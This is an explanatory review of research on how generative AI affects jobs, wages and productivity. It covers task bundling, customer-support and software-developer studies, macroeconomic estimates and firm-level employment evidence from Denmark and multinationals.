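In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "People should stop training radiologists now." He expected AI to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) found that demand for radiologists had risen. The American College of Radiology calls the shortage of radiologists a crisis, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. The college also lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by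 US regulators, which find possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help draft reports.

AI took over or sped up some of the radiologist's tasks, but radiologists also compare a scan with the patient's history, judge how urgent the case is, discuss it with surgeons and sign the report. The shortage of radiologists shows that a profession can grow while AI becomes common in its best-known task. It doesn't prove that AI raised demand for radiologists, because the ageing population also needs more scans.

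The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu build on such cases in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026), which asks why firms give varied tasks to one person instead of dividing them among specialists. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) lists several reasons Garicano gave in a talk. Some tasks have to be synchronised, and some provide knowledge that helps with the next. In other cases an employer can judge only the combined result, so one person has to be responsible for all of it.

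In a related paper, *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano and colleagues argue that the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. The taxi driver in the opening example has a weak bundle of tasks, because an app can take bookings and fares once the car drives itself. The radiologist's bundle is stronger, since someone who has not studied the scan will find it hard to advise the surgeon.

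*Workflows and Automation* also models how doing one task can make a worker better at another, which is a further reason to keep tasks together. A radiologist might keep reading ordinary scans to stay good at the difficult ones, even if AI could read the ordinary ones. In this model, automating the first few related tasks changes output little, because people keep doing some of them for practice. Automating the rest has a larger effect, since nobody needs the practice any more.

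### What workers do with the time they save

Automating one task also leaves more time for the others. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which a weakness in one task lowers the value of all the others, so they multiply the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Imas sets out the model for a worker who divides $h$ hours equally among $n$ tasks and achieves quality $a$ per hour. Output is $(ah/n)^n$. If machines take over $k$ of the tasks at quality $q$, the worker can divide the same hours among fewer tasks, and output becomes

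$$q^k\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

A worker with five tasks and a 40-hour week spends eight hours on each. After a machine takes over one task, the worker has ten hours for each of the other four and does each of them 25 percent better. Because the quality of the tasks multiplies to give output, output becomes 2.44 times as large if the machine is as good as the worker was. Output rises as long as the machine is more than about 41 percent as good as the worker was.

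The size of this gain depends on the assumption that 25 percent more time makes work 25 percent better. If the extra time made each task only 5 percent better, the machine would need to reach about 82 percent of the worker's quality for there to be any gain. The gain also requires the worker to spend the saved time on other tasks, and an agent who spends it checking the machine's answers has less time for them.

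Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise when firms automate part of a job, and that exposure scores overstate displacement if they only add up the tasks AI could do. But firms don't always employ more workers when each worker becomes more productive. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 percent. If the labour needed per unit fell by 90 percent, customers would have to buy ten times as much to keep everyone employed. Better quality could bring in some of that extra business, but an accounting firm's clients, for example, don't need ten times as many tax returns.

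### When bundling stops protecting the job

Bundling protects a job only while some of its tasks still need a person. Imas points out that automating the last of these tasks is worth far more to the firm than automating an earlier one, because the firm can then do without the worker. If 200 people earn 60,000 dollars each, a machine that automates their last remaining task saves up to 12 million dollars a year. The same machine might save very little if the workers still had 19 other tasks to do. A job can therefore become more valuable as AI takes over its tasks and then disappear suddenly. Imas considers long-haul truck drivers more at risk than management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores, because driving makes up most of a trucker's job.

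A firm can also break up the bundle of tasks that makes up a job. Garicano regards this as a greater threat to workers than automation, because AI can make the pieces cheaper to coordinate. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), Gans finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, so that someone else can use its output without reconstructing how it was produced. If operating the machine requires knowledge of the rest of the work, the job may become broader instead. Bundling may also protect only the senior worker. A lawyer who drafts contracts with AI keeps the job, but may no longer need the assistant who used to draft them.

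Even workers who keep their jobs may earn less. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that wages rise when AI removes a job's simple tasks, because fewer people are qualified for what remains, and fall when it removes the expert tasks, because more people can do the job. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, describes how computers took over similar arithmetic and record-checking from accounting clerks and inventory clerks. This had been the simpler part of the accounting clerks' job, and their wages rose, but it had been the more skilled part of the inventory clerks' job, and their wages fell.

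Variety alone does little to protect a job from automation. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports Garicano's example of a shop greeter or receptionist, whose visitors all want different things. A kiosk may still replace the worker, because few of the requests are hard to answer.

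## How much does generative AI raise productivity, from single tasks to whole firms?

Generative AI can make workers much faster at single tasks such as answering a customer or writing code. The gain for a finished product is usually smaller because people still do many of the steps in between. It is smaller again across a whole economy, where much of the work involves little use of AI. Estimates of how much AI will add to annual total factor productivity growth over the next decade range from less than 0.1 to about 0.7 percentage points. The size of the gain matters to workers because automation raises labour demand only if its productivity effect outweighs displacement.

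### An early test in customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some agents an assistant that used GPT-3, a language model several generations older than today's. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

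The company could train only a few agents at a time, so agents on the same team got the assistant in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in each agent's results after getting the assistant with the change among agents whose access stayed the same that month. Managers decided who went first and may have favoured stronger agents, but a small pilot with randomly chosen agents gave similar results.

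With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2. Their chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became nearly 4 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of issues resolved barely changed.

The least skilled fifth of agents gained the most, resolving 36 percent more issues per hour. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months on the job as agents without it did after more than six.

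Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. When software failures took the assistant offline for a few hours, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, so they had probably learned from it. The best agents had less to learn, and they may have sent adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies themselves.

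In their 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo gave automated customer service as an example of so-so automation. It replaced staff, but people generally considered the service poor, so the productivity gain was probably small. The AI assistant in the later study advised agents instead of replacing them. Resolving 15 percent more issues per hour means using about 13 percent less labour per issue, not counting the cost of the software. Customers were as satisfied as before, which suggests AI need not make service worse. But a human agent still approved every reply, so the result doesn't show how well the AI would have done alone.

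### Newer experiments

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a larger experiment in early 2024 with 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). A chatbot dealt with each customer first, and agents took over the cases it could not resolve, such as disputed refunds and late deliveries. Alibaba gave about half of the agents, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested what the problem was and how to solve it.

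Agents with access identified the problem 7.9 percent faster, but their chats were only 1.1 percent shorter. One reason is that they used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that if agents used one in every chat, they would identify the problem 27.6 percent faster and their chats would be 4.1 percent shorter.

The remaining difference arises because identifying the problem takes up little of the chat, on average 36 seconds out of nearly 8 minutes. Cutting that step by 27.6 percent shortens the chat by only about 2 percent. The rest of the estimated reduction probably came from later in the chat, where agents also replied faster and customers wrote less.

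Customers gave slightly higher ratings to agents with the assistant. But they were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38 percent of chats. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These agents were handling several chats at once, and they spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant.

For programmers, the evidence on who gains is less consistent. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an early AI assistant that suggested the next lines of code completed 26 percent more tasks, though this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 6 to 46 percent. Less experienced developers gained more.

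A later study of about 160,000 developers found the opposite pattern. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. The results may differ because support agents can judge a suggested reply quickly, while programmers need experience to spot faults in code that looks right.

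A 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, while other studies of similar tools found gains of 35 to 40 percent. All these results go out of date quickly. Alibaba's experiment appeared in 2026 but tested a system from 2023, and programmers now use agents that can write and test a whole feature by themselves.

### A company that set out to double its output

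In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review, and merging adds it to the product. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

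AI probably caused only part of this increase, because output also rose for reasons that affected everyone, possibly including pressure from the target itself. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to that of coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent at the level of use reached in April 2026. About 12 percentage points of that came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

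Even the 46 percent is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and those with more work may have used AI more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company was unusually keen on AI, so they regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

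The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a target like this gave them a reason to. They worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes both increased faster than routine maintenance. Some of those fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code, but the data can't show whether they did.

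Total pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each person had about twice as many to check. The company handed much of this work to AI reviewers.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a person wrote comments | about 39% | about 21% |

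Developers did not reverse merged changes more often, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but this measure would miss code that works now and is hard to change later. AI made developers more productive at writing code and also took over part of the reviewing. The gain was largest in newer projects, at 44 percent. In projects started before 2022, it was 12 percent and not clearly different from zero.

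### From code to finished software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software for customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains beyond pull requests. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

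The study covered three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take on a task and return a pull request. Developers made about 40 percent more commits (small saved sets of changes) with autocomplete, about 140 percent more when they also used supervised agents, and 180 percent more with all three.

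| With all three generations of tools | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers with all three kinds of tool wrote 17 times as many lines of code but published only 30 percent more releases, which are versions of the software that people can install and use. Lines of code are therefore a very poor measure of what AI adds, since a longer program isn't necessarily better.

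Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large online stores for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them. Neither dataset covers software that companies write for their own use, where AI might save money without producing anything to download.

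The study was observational, and it may overstate the effect of a tool if developers adopt it just as they start a large project. But the results for autocomplete are close to those of earlier experiments, and tools without AI did not produce the same pattern. Counting releases could also understate the gain if each release now contains more than it used to.

### Why slow steps limit the gain

The gap between code and releases follows largely from arithmetic. Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of the time needed for a release, and people spend the other 70 percent on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and publishing. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, the time per release falls to

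$$0.7+\frac{0.3}{2.8}\approx0.81$$

of its old level. The same people can then produce $1/0.81$, or about 1.24 times as many releases, an increase of 24 percent. If coding took no time at all, the increase would still be only 43 percent. But if AI also made the other steps twice as fast, output would rise by about 119 percent, so speeding up the slow steps can be worth more than a better coding tool.

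This example assumes that developers can move the time they save to the other steps. If they can't, the gain is smaller. Demirer and colleagues describe software production as a chain in which each step combines the output of the previous one with more human effort. If the earlier step produces $A$ times as much and human effort in the next step stays the same, the output of the next step rises by a factor of

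$$\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

The weight $\theta$ measures how much the next step depends on the earlier step's output, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between that output and human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, so more code is a poor substitute for the time someone spends checking it. With $\theta$ at 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next step's output by 21 percent, and no amount of code would raise it by more than 26 percent. If $\sigma$ were 1, doubling the code would raise output by 41 percent, and there would be no upper limit.

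Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" if production needs all of them and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, partly because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1, and in their model the elasticity between tasks must be lower still.

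The history of computers suggests that computing does not easily replace other inputs. Computer chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computer equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on it as its price fell.

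*Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports that unlimited productivity in software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2 percent, roughly software's share of GDP. The calculation leaves out what programmers could produce if they moved to other work, and any new uses people might find for software if it were free. It still shows why a very large productivity gain in one occupation can have a small effect on GDP.

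Automation is still important despite weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Improving machines in a fixed set of tasks soon adds little because the other tasks limit output, so most of the gain comes from using machines in more tasks. The estimate depends on a list of which tasks firms had automated and when, which Jones and Tonetti compiled with the help of ChatGPT.

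Their model also suggests why so-so automation can improve after firms adopt it. If a firm switches a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than the worker, it saves almost nothing at first, and the gain comes later as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs.

### What reaches a firm's accounts

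A firm gains from a faster developer only if the extra work is worth more than the AI costs. At the company that set out to double its output, monthly spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests grew far less over the same period, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Even so, the tool could pay for itself. If a developer costs the company 15,000 dollars a month, 856 dollars is about 6 percent of that, so the company would break even with roughly 6 percent more useful output. A 24 percent increase in finished software, as in the example above, would be well worth the money. But if the additional code led to no new sales or savings, the company would only have higher costs. He and colleagues measured pull requests, not revenue, so their study can't show how much the additional code was worth to the company.

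Generative AI can also lower a firm's costs in ways that output per hour doesn't measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer agents left after the company introduced the assistant, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed. About 60 percent of agents in the industry leave each year, and replacing one in the United States costs between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars. For a firm with 1,000 American agents, reducing departures from 60 to 55 percent would save between 500,000 and 1 million dollars a year.

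Evidence on whole companies is less clear than evidence on particular tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe two studies from 2022, before most firms had heard of generative AI. One detected no relationship between investment in AI and firms' results, while the other found that firms that invested in AI went on to grow faster and have higher market values. Neither establishes the effect of AI, because firms that invest in it differ from others in many ways and might have grown faster anyway.

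Profits are also an imperfect measure of productivity. If every customer-support firm gets the same AI assistant and competition forces them all to cut prices, their customers receive the gain and their profits stay the same. A firm that cuts staff can report higher profits even if its service gets worse. Output per worker avoids both problems only if statisticians adjust for the lower prices and measure the quality of service.

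### From single tasks to the whole economy

To estimate the effect on a whole economy, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a result that economists call Hulten's theorem. For small improvements, the gain in total factor productivity is

$$\text{gain}=\text{share of output in affected tasks}\times\text{average cost saving}.$$

If a task accounts for 2 percent of GDP and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, the economy gains 0.2 percent.

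The calculation dates from 2024. Acemoglu took the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, by which AI could affect tasks worth about 20 percent of the economy. A study of computer vision suggested that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of such tasks within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of the economy. For the saving, Acemoglu averaged the customer-support study and an experiment with professional writing, and arrived at 27 percent of labour costs. Because labour is only a little more than half of total costs, the overall saving was about 14 percent. The gain was therefore

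$$0.046\times0.144\approx0.0066,$$

or about 0.7 percent over ten years. That adds less than 0.1 percentage points to growth each year. Acemoglu thought the true figure might be lower still, because the early studies covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI to learn.

Later evidence has changed the first input most. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, at least a fifth of workers used generative AI in more than 40 percent of tasks by 2026. If all tasks were the same size, that would be at least 8 percent of the economy's work, compared with the 4.6 percent that Acemoglu expected after ten years. But a worker who regularly uses AI for a task may do so only some of the time, as Alibaba's agents did, so the survey shows that AI has spread widely but not how much of the work it does.

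The exposure scores are only a rough guide to where people use AI. Their imprecision matters less for Acemoglu's calculation than for a forecast about one occupation, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

The 27 percent saving has held up better than one might expect given AI's progress since then. Programmers with the newest tools need 64 percent less labour per commit but only 23 percent less per release, which is much closer to what customers pay for. If other kinds of work also have slow steps before the product is finished, better AI will increase the average saving only as it speeds up those steps too.

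Higher estimates mostly come from putting larger numbers into the same formula. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), for example, assumes that AI affects more occupations and affects them more strongly. Jones and Tonetti cite a calculation by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7 percent over a decade.

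| Share of output in affected tasks | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu's inputs) | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| 20% (all the tasks Acemoglu counted as exposed) | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 35% | 7% |
| 49% | 14.4% | 7% |

A gain of 7 percent thus requires AI either to reach about half of the economy or to save far more in each task than the early studies found. Either is possible within ten years, given how quickly the tools have improved. But the formula becomes less accurate as the savings grow. If tasks are weak links, meaning that the least productive ones limit total output, then greatly reducing the cost of some tasks raises productivity by less than the product of the two numbers.

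Critics object more to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that AI's most important effects would come from its use in scientific research, which could double the rate of productivity growth. Making customer chats cheaper raises output once, whereas faster research could make output grow faster year after year.

Jones and Tonetti let machines take over research tasks as well as production, so automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. They still find that growth speeds up slowly if AI continues the historical pattern, reaching only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Research also has weak links. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

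In a second scenario, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links, which economists treat as a serious limit on growth. Both of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios assume past speeds of automation, so they would be too cautious if AI learns to choose hypotheses as well as test them, and does so faster than the computer industry ever automated its work.

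Labour demand depends more on the saving in each task than on the number of tasks. A saving of 27 percent means that labour costs about 1.4 times as much as AI, far below the break-even ratio of 5.3 in the earlier example with fixed capital. If AI took over more tasks at this saving and the capital stock stayed the same, output would rise further but the wage bill would fall further. This applies only to tasks that AI takes over completely, not to those that agents and programmers still do with its help.

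## What happens to employment in firms that adopt AI?

Firms that adopt AI have so far adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people for some jobs rather than by dismissing staff. Total employment in large firms has barely changed, but staffing has shifted towards senior workers. Small Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 now employ clearly fewer people than their earlier growth implied, though AI may not be the cause. All these results compare adopters with other firms, so they leave out most of what happens to jobs at the adopters' rivals.

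### Adopters differ from other firms before they adopt

Almost 90 percent of European firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 60 percent of firms with fewer than ten, according to a European Central Bank study reported in Cyprus Mail (*AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds*, 2026). *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) finds that in Denmark, digital infrastructure also predicts adoption, and the education of a firm's workforce helps predict which kind of AI it uses.

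These differences can make a simple comparison misleading, a problem economists call selection. Suppose employment was already growing by 5 percent a year at future adopters and by 2 percent at other firms. If AI slowed the adopters' growth to 4 percent, they would still grow twice as fast as the others, and AI would appear to create jobs.

Comparing a firm with its own past can also mislead, because the economy changes too. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied large firms that were offered an AI coding assistant. Among those that never bought it, monthly hiring fell from 2.7 percent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. If hiring at the adopters had slowed by the same amount, a before-and-after comparison would have made the decline look like an effect of AI.

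Most studies therefore compare the change at adopters with the change at other firms. In the example, growth slowed by 1 percentage point at adopters and didn't change at other firms, so the estimated effect of AI is a 1-point reduction in growth. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed equally without AI. The European Central Bank study instead compared AI users with non-users after adjusting for size, age, investment, profitability and several other characteristics. These controls can't account for unrecorded differences, such as more ambitious managers.

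A stronger method uses an instrument, something that makes a firm more likely to adopt AI but affects its employment in no other way. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used the universities from which firms had traditionally recruited, since some of these later produced more graduates with AI skills. They found that adopters needed fewer people in exposed occupations, but that higher productivity raised their demand for labour elsewhere. These displacement and productivity effects roughly cancelled out, so total employment changed little. The data cover 2010 to 2023, so they mostly describe AI from before ChatGPT.

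### Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023

Employment adjusts slowly, so researchers need to know which firms adopted early. Denmark's statistical office has asked firms about AI every year since 2022, when the EU's statistical office dropped the question. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) matched the answers to a monthly register of every wage payment in Denmark. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, almost entirely because of tools that generate text and code.

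To deal with selection, Bonin and colleagues projected each firm's 2021–2022 employment trend forward and measured how far its later employment departed from it. They then compared firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms in the same detailed industry that reported no AI use.

| Adopters of 2023, relative to non-adopters | Employment compared with earlier trend |
|---|---|
| All adopters, after two years | −6% |
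| All adopters, late 2025 | −11% |
| Fewer than 100 full-time staff, late 2025 | about −15% |
| 100 or more full-time staff, late 2025 | no clear change |

A firm can be below its trend and still be growing. If a firm with 50 employees had been growing by 10 percent a year, it would have about 67 after three more years at that rate. If it has 59 instead, it is about 11 percent below trend even though it has grown by nine people.

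The gap came from less hiring, not from more departures. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about 24 percent below trend. Employment fell 25 percent below trend in occupations exposed to AI and 7 percent in others, with larger falls among young graduates. Wages did not respond. *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) had explained in June that comparing adopters with non-adopters could hardly have found a wage effect. Firms in the same industry compete for the same workers, so if AI lowers the pay for an occupation, it does so at both groups of firms.

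The larger fall in exposed occupations fits displacement. But displacement doesn't explain why these firms also employed fewer people than expected in other occupations. If AI had made their products cheaper and brought in more customers, they should have needed more people in those occupations. About half of adopters reported that AI had not yet been profitable, so the productivity effect may have been small. The firms may also have adopted AI as part of a plan to cut costs, in which case they would have hired less even without AI.

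Large adopters shifted employment from exposed occupations to others, while their total employment stayed on trend. This could mean that growth from AI made up for displacement, or that the firms reassigned staff and AI did not make them grow.

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, because a firm's overall strategy may drive its decisions about both AI and staffing. Relying on trends adds further uncertainty, because firms that grew unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, as economies recovered from the pandemic, were likely to slow down later with or without AI. If such firms were more common among small adopters than among non-adopters, their slowdown would look like an effect of AI. Adopters and non-adopters both followed their trends closely before 2023, but this is only weak evidence that the trends were reliable, because the economists fitted them to those same years. The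 measured gap also grew steadily over time, as an error in a trend would.

The June version of the study covered about 4,000 firms and found a gap of 8 percent over two years, or about 14 percent after reweighting the non-adopters to resemble adopters more closely. The decline also remained when larger firms were given more weight. This result is hard to reconcile with the September finding that the decline came entirely from small firms, so the split by size is less certain than the overall decline.

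Even if AI caused the whole gap, it has had little effect on total Danish employment, because the firms that fell behind employ few people. Industries exposed to AI lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to adoption. These industries also had more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

### Foreign affiliates and the shift to senior staff

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, apply the task model to individual firms. They split the change in a firm's demand for labour after it adopts AI into a productivity effect, which is the same for all its workers, and a change in task content, which differs by type of worker. In simplified form, the firm's employment of worker type $j$ changes by

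$$d\ln L_j=d\ln P+d\ln\Gamma_j,$$

where $P$ stands for the productivity effect and $\Gamma_j$ for the task content of that type.

One study analysed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, from January 2021 to March 2026. It counted a company as an adopter if it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI.

To isolate the effect of adoption, Chandar and Klein Teeselink compared foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates of companies that had not. If an American company adopts AI, its Brazilian subsidiary will probably get it too, even if nothing about the Brazilian business called for it. The comparison therefore removes the influence of local conditions, but a parent company that adopts AI may make other changes at the same time that also affect its subsidiaries, such as reorganising its offices worldwide.

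At the affiliates of AI adopters, senior employment rose by 6.7 percent, junior employment fell by 3 percent, and the junior share of the workforce fell by 1.9 percentage points, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). The junior share fell mainly because the affiliates employed more senior people. Chandar and Klein Teeselink consider the evidence for growth in total employment only suggestive.

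After these changes, a hypothetical affiliate with 300 junior and 700 senior employees would have 291 juniors and 747 seniors, and its junior share would fall from 30 to 28 percent. If it had kept all 300 juniors, the share would still have fallen to 28.7 percent, so senior growth accounts for about two thirds of the shift.

The productivity effect is the same for both groups, so the difference in their employment must come from task content. Juniors' task content must have fallen by nearly 10 percent relative to seniors'. But the two employment figures can't determine how large the productivity effect was.

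| Assumed productivity effect | Implied task content, juniors | Implied task content, seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3% | +6.7% |
| +2% | −5% | +4.7% |
| +6.7% | −9.7% | 0% |

In the top row, AI adds nothing to the firm's sales and moves work from juniors to seniors. In the bottom row, juniors lose many more tasks, but the firm's growth saves most of their jobs. Choosing between these cases requires further assumptions or data on output. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's own decomposition suggests that the productivity gains were modest, which would rule out the bottom row if modest means a few percent.

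A rise in seniors' task content may come from seniors taking over juniors' work, like the lawyer in the earlier example who drafts contracts with AI, rather than from new tasks. Senior employment shifted towards occupations exposed to AI, while junior employment appears to have shifted away from them. This pattern is consistent with seniors taking over juniors' work, but also with experienced people doing new work supervising AI systems.

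The measure of adoption is probably more likely to count growing companies as adopters. A firm that uses AI to avoid hiring may never advertise for someone who can use it, so it would not be counted. The affiliate comparison reduces this bias but may not remove it, because companies that expand in one country often expand in others. The bias could help explain why adopters in this study seem to grow, while small adopters in Denmark fall behind.

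### A test based on software contracts

Raymond and Dillon used a better way to separate the effect of AI from firms' reasons for adopting it. Many large firms pay GitHub, which Microsoft owns, to host their code. In January 2023 GitHub began selling them Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it. A large firm can adopt such a tool only after its legal, security and purchasing staff approve it. They already meet at set intervals to review the GitHub contract, so adding Copilot is easiest then. Firms had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so whether a firm's review came early or late should have had nothing to do with its hiring plans.

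Raymond and Dillon study 5,414 multinational firms that together employ 38 percent of American programmers. A year after its scheduled review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still awaiting review, and it hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. For firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, they estimate that it reduced technical hiring by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39.

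The number of people leaving and the total number of technical staff did not change. The average firm in the study has 8,000 employees, so hiring 16 fewer people in a quarter reduces its workforce by only 0.2 percent. A study of large firms can therefore easily miss a sharp fall in hiring if it measures only total employment.

Contract reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. This makes it unlikely that reviews simply coincide with budget cuts. Firms also advertised fewer technical jobs but filled them as quickly as before, so they wanted fewer workers and were not struggling to find them.

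Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent. Hiring of experienced engineers did not change, but those hired had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before. In the first year, Copilot therefore displaced more junior coding work than it created by making software cheaper to produce. The estimates combine these two effects, so they can't show how large each was. They also don't cover autonomous coding agents, since the data end in June 2025. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though a finding that Copilot reduces hiring does not obviously help Microsoft sell it.

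The two studies of large companies differ on senior staff. Chandar and Klein Teeselink find that senior employment grows, but Raymond and Dillon find no increase in hiring of experienced software engineers. The difference may come from other occupations, since Chandar and Klein Teeselink study whole workforces.

### Why another Danish study found no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, also linked a survey to Danish pay records, but found no effect on employment. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, customer support specialists and teachers. About 43 percent said their employer encouraged them to use AI chatbots.

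Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots with those that did not, before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. By December 2024, total hours had changed by about the same amount in both groups, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2 percent. Hiring and departures did not differ either, even where the employer also provided its own chatbot and training.

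Their results for individual workers show how misleading selection can be. People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. But they already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, and the gap did not grow afterwards.

Selection may be less of a problem for the comparison of workplaces. Within an occupation, characteristics such as a firm's size, age and productivity explain only 1.3 percent of the differences in whether employers encourage chatbots. Employers could still differ in ways the registers don't record.

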